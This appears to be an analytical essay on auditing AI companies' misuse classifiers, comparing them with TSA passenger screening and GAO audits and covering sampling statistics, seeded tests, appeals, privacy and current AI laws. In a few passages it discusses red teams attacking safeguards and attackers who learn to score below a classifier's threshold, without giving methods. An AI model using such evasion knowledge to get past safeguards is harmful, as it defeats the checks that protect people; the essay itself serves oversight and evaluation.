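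EU data protection law also limits decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions under a contract, the person affected can ask for human review. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this law to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A ban from an AI service might count as a similarly serious effect for someone whose work depends on the service, though a single weaker answer probably wouldn't.

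### What screeners could disclose

The case for secrecy is strongest for exact rules, and much weaker for most of the other things an outsider would want to know.

| What the screener discloses | What an attacker learns | What others can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules and thresholds | How to avoid a flag | Check every rule for errors and bias |
| Categories of blocked activity | Little they couldn't guess | Tell whether their work is likely to be flagged |
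| Error rates | Possibly which category is weakest | Judge whether the screening works |
| Outcomes of flags and appeals | Very little | See how many flags led to anything |
| Exact rules, but only to a cleared auditor | Nothing, unless the auditor leaks them | Read the auditor's conclusions |

Anthropic has published a detailed list of cybersecurity uses that its classifiers should block, such as phishing to deliver malware, and uses they should allow, such as log analysis. The list does not reveal what wording triggers the classifiers. A criminal gains almost nothing from reading that Anthropic blocks ransomware, but defenders can use the list to plan their work and recognise false positives.

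Companies need to be a little more careful when disclosing error rates. If a company revealed that it caught 99% of chemical weapons requests but only 80% of radiological ones, attackers would know to concentrate on radiological weapons. It could instead publish an average and give the breakdown to an auditor. The TSA withheld even the number of mistakes that screeners made in applying Secure Flight's decisions, though a terrorist could not have used a national total to work out how to get past any particular checkpoint.

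An auditor who sees the exact rules must also be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion. Researchers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July change. Anthropic's announcement gives the company's summary of their findings, which is that they agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". In the case of SPOT, GAO itself published an unfavourable conclusion, even though DHS objected to releasing the details.

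## The audit evidence that would justify screening

Congress once barred TSA from using a new prescreening system until the agency had shown that it worked, and Congress had GAO check the evidence. A misuse classifier needs similar evidence, especially if a company uses its flags to ban people or report them to the police. The hardest figure to get is how much misuse the classifier misses, and none of the main AI laws requires that figure.

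### CAPPS II and its 32 test records

Airlines had used a simple prescreening program, the Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), since 1998. It applied a set of rules to each booking and, by TSA's estimate, marked about 15% of passengers for extra checks. TSA expected the replacement, CAPPS II, to mark only 1% to 3%.

CAPPS II was far more ambitious. A commercial data company would score how likely it was that a passenger's name, address, phone number and date of birth were genuine. TSA would then search government records, including intelligence, and rate the passenger's risk as acceptable, unknown or unacceptable. Passengers rated unknown would get extra checks, and those rated unacceptable would be denied a boarding pass and have to meet with the police.

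In 2003, Congress listed eight issues that TSA had to resolve before deploying the system, including database accuracy, search tool accuracy, privacy, and redress for passengers. When GAO reported in February 2004, TSA had fully resolved one, because DHS had set up an internal oversight board. The board was already struggling to keep up with the 50 or so large projects it had to review.

TSA wanted 1.5 million passenger records for its tests. One airline agreed to supply some but pulled out after bad publicity, and TSA had similar trouble with another airline and a reservation company. It tested the search tools on 32 simulated records instead, made from the itineraries of staff and contractors who volunteered. TSA officials said the test had shown that the tools were effective. But even if the system had made no mistakes on 32 records, its true error rate could have been as high as 9%. And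 the volunteers presumably included no terrorists, so the test couldn't show whether the system would catch one.

DHS cancelled CAPPS II in August 2004.

### Secure Flight's ten conditions

Secure Flight, the replacement, had the narrower job of comparing passengers with watch lists. In October 2004, Congress set ten conditions that DHS had to certify before TSA could use the system beyond testing. They covered redress, false positives, stress testing and the accuracy of the search tools, an oversight board, safeguards against abuse, protection from hackers, oversight of the system's use, privacy, states with unusual transport needs, and cost estimates. By March 2005, TSA had met one of the ten, according to GAO.

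DHS certified on 24 September 2008 that it had met all ten conditions. In January 2009, GAO reported that TSA had generally not achieved five of them. For example, TSA had not stress-tested the system, although its own plans called for this, and it had skipped 10 of the 14 performance requirements in an earlier round of tests. TSA did much of the missing work over the next three months. By April, GAO judged that TSA had generally achieved nine conditions and partly achieved the tenth, on costs and schedules.

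TSA tested for false positives and misses differently. It set a target for false positives and checked it in January 2009, while both the airlines and Secure Flight were matching the same passengers. For misses, it relied on a contractor's test with made-up passengers and a made-up watch list. The system missed some people the contractor considered matches, partly because the contractor accepted a wider range of birth dates than TSA did. TSA's intelligence staff reviewed the missed records and decided they did not pose an unacceptable risk. The staff may have been right, since a wider range would have caused more false positives. But they decided which misses mattered after seeing them, and the miss rate is secret.

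GAO also recommended that TSA keep testing the system's accuracy after launch, and TSA agreed. But in 2017, GAO reported that TSA still could not measure how many listed people the system missed. A contractor finished suitable test data in spring 2018, nine years after the recommendation. According to GAO, TSA then planned to run the test regularly and before every technical change.

Congress had asked TSA to show that the system could predict which passengers might be a threat, but this part of the accuracy condition was never tested. GAO treated it as not applicable because Secure Flight only matched names to lists. But from 2010, TSA used the system to pick out some high-risk passengers who might not be on any list, which the 2009 assessment couldn't have covered. An AI company may retrain a classifier several times a year, so an audit of one version should expire when the next one replaces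 it, or the company should at least rerun the tests.

The conditions also meant that airlines kept doing the matching for years. Their watch lists left out some known suspects because the government was reluctant to share intelligence with private firms.

Congress set no such conditions for SPOT before TSA took it nationwide. Between March 2007 and July 2009, while Secure Flight was waiting for approval, TSA increased the number of behaviour detection officers almost fifteenfold. By 2010, SPOT cost $212 million a year. TSA told GAO that nobody had rigorously validated a large security screening programme based on behaviour, which was a good reason to test SPOT before expanding it. Secure Flight's tests were incomplete, but they exposed problems while TSA could still fix them cheaply.

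### An accuracy rate that left out approvals

An audit can also measure the wrong group. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2013) examines how TSA vetted port workers, airport workers and drivers of hazardous materials. Contractors made the first decision on cases that needed human review. TSA required them to be right at least 95% of the time, and by its own figures they met that requirement.

But the accuracy rate generally covered only applicants whom the contractors had rejected. Approvals made up more than 90% of the port-worker and driver cases. TSA rechecked about 7% of those approvals but left the results out of the rate, which it used in deciding what to pay the contractor. If a contractor had approved every applicant, none of its mistakes would have counted against it in the rate.

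According to GAO, TSA later included approvals in the rate and had staff recheck an average of 50 a day. If they rechecked 12,500 approvals in a year and found no mistakes, the true error rate would very probably be below one in 4,000. That limit is useful for background checks, where a wrong approval may be a fairly ordinary mistake.

Like TSA before the change, an AI company that reviews only flagged conversations and appealed bans can learn how often it wrongly stops people but not how often it fails to detect misuse.

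### Definitions and blind review

Before anyone sees a result, an auditor of a misuse classifier should define in writing what counts as dangerous. Dual-use requests need the most care, because Anthropic doesn't count blocking a legitimate penetration tester as a false positive. Reviewers could label these requests separately, and the auditor could publish the false positive rate with and without them. The auditor should also define in advance what counts as success for a ban or a police report, so that nobody can later point to an arrest on an old warrant instead.

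The auditor then draws one random sample from the flagged exchanges and another from the unflagged ones, and mixes them together. Reviewers shouldn't know which exchanges the classifier flagged, and they should have the same information and follow the same steps for both samples. In the 2011 SPOT trial, officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, and the passengers chosen for their behaviour were already closer to the threshold for calling the police.

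Hiding the flags from reviewers is hard because flagged exchanges often end in a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Showing reviewers only the user's messages would hide the flags, but reviewers sometimes need the answer to tell what the user wanted. The auditor could instead run every sampled request through the same unprotected model in a sealed environment and show reviewers those answers. Some of the answers would be dangerous, so the reviewers would have to work under tight security.

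At least two people should judge each exchange separately, and the auditor should publish how often they agree. If experts often disagree about whether a request is dangerous, the error rates depend heavily on which expert the auditor hired.

### What 10,000 clean exchanges prove

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and find no misuse. This sounds reassuring. To see how much it proves, let $p$ be the share of unflagged exchanges that are dangerous. The chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

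$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 10,000 exchanges, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. In a service with 10 million exchanges, the classifier could therefore have missed up to about 3,000 dangerous ones.

In the earlier worked example, 10 of the 10 million exchanges are dangerous, and the classifier catches 9 or 10 of them. An auditor who confirmed 9 true flags and found nothing dangerous in 10,000 unflagged exchanges could conclude only that the detection rate was between 0.3% and 100%. If the classifier had missed 10 dangerous exchanges, reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million unflagged exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At two minutes each, that would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

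Random samples work better for more common threats. If one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous, the same classifier catches 950 and misses 50. If reviewers found no dangerous exchanges in a random sample of 100,000 unflagged ones, the upper limit would be 300 misses, which means a detection rate of at least 76%. Reading that many exchanges is a lot of work, but a large company could afford it.

These limits assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they overlook 30% of dangerous exchanges, as people did with rare targets in the visual search experiments, the limit in the first example rises from 3,000 to about 4,300. False positives by reviewers can distort the estimate more. A reviewer who calls one in every 1,000 harmless exchanges dangerous will report 10 misses in a sample of 10,000, which scales up to 10,000 across the service even if the true number is zero. The base-rate problem therefore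 affects the audit as well as the classifier, so a second person should check every miss that a reviewer reports.

### Sampling more heavily among high scores

Reviewers can find more misses by reading mostly exchanges that scored just below the threshold. The auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling. If exchange $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of being in the sample, a miss found there stands for $1/\pi_i$ misses in the whole traffic, and the estimated total is

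$$\hat{M} = \sum_{\text{misses found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

In the example with 50 misses, 40 of them might be among the 100,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores. A simple random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would find 0.05 misses on average, so it would nearly always find none. If reviewers instead drew 9,000 of the 10,000 at random from the high-scoring group, they would find about three or four misses there. Each would represent about 11, because reviewers would have read 9% of the group, and the resulting estimate would be close to 40.

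The other 10 misses are among 9.9 million low-scoring exchanges. Reviewers read only 1,000 of these, so they have about a one in 1,000 chance of finding any of the misses. If they found one, it would count as 9,900 misses and make the estimate far too high. If they find none, the upper limit on misses in this part of the traffic is about 30,000, ten times the limit from the simple random sample.

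*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) shows the same problem in a real study of software that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. Reviewers found one report that the software had missed, and it counted as only 4.9 misses because they had sampled its group heavily. The 27 reports that the software had correctly passed over represented about 1,477 reports, or about 55 each. If one of those 27 had also been a miss, it would probably have added far more to the estimated total of misses than the first.

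The estimate is right on average as long as every exchange has some chance of selection. But it is precise only if most misses score high, and the most worrying attackers are those who have learned to score low. So the auditor should also use information the classifier didn't have to choose exchanges to sample heavily. These could include exchanges flagged by a differently built classifier, and exchanges from new accounts linked to banned ones or from accounts that other companies or the police have warned about.

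Even then, the results may be imprecise. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tested a scanner that looks for violations in records of AI agents' work. The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each set of tasks, because they expected real violations to be rare. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the detection rate had wide margins of error.

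### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the auditor already knows where the dangerous cases are, so they don't have to search for misses. Airports use two kinds. In one, software adds pictures of guns and explosives to the X-ray images of passengers' bags, and the officer has to call for a search. In the other, undercover testers try to carry knives, guns or fake bombs through the checkpoint. By 2017, TSA was running about 12,000 undercover tests a year, according to GAO.

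In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired a contractor to test screeners at 40 airports, and they did worse than in the same tests run by local TSA staff at those airports. GAO concluded that the official pass rates had probably been too high. TSA responded by sending in testing teams from headquarters. It also began a covert test of its behaviour detection officers in October 2016, but had no plans to continue after a first phase at four airports.

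An outside auditor should send the seeded requests to an AI company through ordinary-looking accounts, at times the company doesn't know. The requests should test the whole process, including the human reviewers, because the system still misses a planted threat if the classifier flags it but a reviewer dismisses it.

If the auditor plants 100 dangerous requests and the system catches 95, the true detection rate for requests of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. No affordable random sample of real requests could give such a narrow range when only one in a million is dangerous. But the result applies only to requests like the planted ones, so an auditor who fails to think of the harder cases will overestimate how much misuse the system catches.

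Some of the planted threats should be plans spread over many requests. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company to test software that looks for disloyal or careless employees. One simulated employee copies files on one day, compresses them on another and moves them out on a third, so a detector that examines each day separately cannot detect the full sequence. The auditor also needs harmless requests that look suspicious, because a classifier that flags everything would catch every planted threat. In Flynt's tests, some AI models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in the number of false alarms they raised earlier in the process.

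Random samples of unflagged exchanges can reveal whether the seeds were too easy to detect. The more common threat in the earlier example had 950 confirmed true flags. If the seeded detection rate of 95% applies to real traffic, the classifier missed about 50 cases. A random sample of 100,000 unflagged exchanges would then usually contain none or one of them, and would contain three or more only about 1% of the time. An auditor who found three should suspect that real attackers are doing something the seeds didn't imitate.

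Seeding a live service with test requests has its own risks. A planted request that the classifier misses may produce real instructions for a weapon, so the auditor needs a way to intercept the answer. Somebody at the company also has to know which accounts are fake, or the police may investigate one as a real user.

### Error rates by group and records of appeals

Random samples contain too few people from small groups to reveal unequal treatment. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on auditing data releases, notes that if 2% of records belong to a group, finding 500 of that group's records can mean screening about 25,000. Even if none of 500 harmless exchanges were flagged, that would show only that the group's false positive rate was below 0.6%, which is 12 times the 0.05% in the worked example.

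The auditor would need about 47,000 harmless exchanges from a group, and as many from everyone else, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the group's false positive rate is 0.1% instead of 0.05%. Nobody has to read these exchanges, because the flag rate for a rare threat is almost the same as the false positive rate. The auditor only needs to know each user's group and count the flags.

Users could volunteer this information in a survey. Nearly all volunteers will be harmless, so they're well suited to measuring false positives, though volunteers were no use for testing whether CAPPS II would catch terrorists. Users who answer may differ from those who don't, so the auditor should also test matched prompts in different dialects.

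Appeal records should show how many people appealed, how long they waited, how many won and why the original decisions in those cases were wrong. In 2008, GAO found that the redress programme for air travellers tracked only how quickly it closed cases. GAO recommended that the programme consider measuring accuracy too, since an office can close cases quickly by rejecting every appeal.

Appeals miss wrongly banned users who never complain, so the auditor should also recheck a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. Anthropic had roughly 11 million of these in the first half of 2026. If reviewers checked 1,000 and found 20 mistakes, there would probably be between 135,000 and 340,000 wrongful bans among the 11 million. That would be a much better estimate than the company's published figures allow, and it would take perhaps a few weeks to produce.

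### Reading strangers' conversations

Sampling real traffic means that somebody reads messages the user thought were private. If reviewers read 10,000 exchanges out of 10 million, each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being read. But for a user who contributed 1,000 of the 10 million, there is a 63% chance that a reviewer reads at least one, and it might be about an illness or a divorce.

CAPPS II stalled on this problem when airlines refused to hand over passenger data, and TSA officials thought they would need a regulation to compel them. An AI company can write audits into its terms of service, but a law would be clearer about what auditors may read and what they may do with it. GAO applied widely used privacy principles to Secure Flight, including that an organisation shouldn't use personal information for a new purpose without consent or legal authority. By that principle, a reviewer measuring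 a classifier shouldn't also collect evidence of, for example, tax evasion.

Some traffic may be impossible to sample. Anthropic lets eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 without having their conversations stored, so a later audit would have nothing to review. The company could sample conversations as they happen, but doing so without those customers' consent would break its promise to them. If they don't consent, any miss rate would apply only to everyone else, and a careful attacker might prefer an account whose conversations aren't stored.

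Seeded tests don't require reading anyone's private messages, and they work on accounts with no retention. These are strong reasons to rely on them first and to keep the random sample as small as its purpose allows. Software can remove names and addresses from the sample before a reviewer sees it, and reviewers can work on machines that don't let them copy anything. But removing names can also remove information the reviewer needs, such as whether a question about how long a poison takes to work refers to a rat or to somebody called Margaret.

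### How much evidence each response needs

A company should need more evidence to prompt a police visit than to give a user a weaker answer. The table sets out the minimum evidence for each response, and each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

| Response to a flag | Evidence before the company starts | Evidence while it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | Detection rate from outside seeded tests; flag rate on real traffic, by subject | Both rates after every retraining; what the weaker model can still do |
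| Ban | Blind review showing that most proposed bans are correct; a working appeal procedure | Rechecks of bans that nobody appealed; error rates by group |
| Police report | A written definition of a credible threat; independent review of the whole conversation | What the police found in each case; a count of similar accounts not reported |

A fallback can be justified even if the classifier has never caught a real attacker, because seeded tests can show that it would catch one, and a harmless user who is wrongly flagged loses little. If a dangerous model is about to launch, a company may reasonably turn on a fallback with only rough estimates of the classifier's error rates and refine the estimates later. That argument is much weaker for bans, since nothing forces a company to start banning people automatically on launch day.

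Tests with planted threats can't justify reports to the police, because precision depends on how many real threats there are, and the auditor decides how many to plant. The company can learn how precise its reports are only by following up on real ones. It could begin with the few cases that worry its reviewers most and ask the police what they found. TSA couldn't do this for its SPOT program because it rarely learned what became of the referrals that air marshals passed on.

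Under the invented costs used earlier, a report needed at least a one in three chance of being right. Suppose the police judged that 70 of 200 reports involved a real threat. The estimated precision would be 35%, just above the minimum, but with the margin of error it could be anywhere from 28% to 42%. If the precision stayed at 35%, the company would need about 3,000 cases in all to be confident that its reports as a group were justified, and some of the weaker reports probably still wouldn't be justified.

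### What AI companies have to show now

Much of the current work on evidence for safeguards uses safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. In 2025, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an example for misuse safeguards, in which a hypothetical developer has a red team attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to get past them, and uses a mathematical model to estimate how much misuse that effort would prevent. This is useful evidence about attackers, but an argument that misuse is unlikely doesn't need a false positive rate, so a company could write a strong safety case for a classifier that blocked half its customers.

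The same year, the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. The institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, and plan how to reassess them after release. The principles are voluntary and don't set a detection rate or a false positive rate.

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't specify error rates for the classifiers they use in this work. The Act does require accuracy figures for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but a chatbot's misuse classifier wouldn't normally be one of these.

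The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to legally requiring classifier error rates, though it covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. Companies that moderate content automatically must publish indicators of their systems' accuracy and possible rate of error. But a company might try to comply by reporting how many of its decisions it later reversed, which would leave out everything the software missed, just as TSA's accuracy rate left out approvals.

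California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Neither law requires a company to measure a classifier's detection rate or false positive rate.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model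 safety’* (Stan, 2026).

These are commitments to have controls and have somebody check them, not to measure error rates. An auditor could confirm that a company runs a misuse classifier and that its board gets regular reports on it without learning how much misuse gets through. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". DHS also judged its own work when it certified that Secure Flight had met all ten conditions, and GAO then found that half of them hadn't been met. The January standards could reduce that risk by requiring each auditor to run its own seeded tests and publish the results alongside the false positive rate on real traffic.
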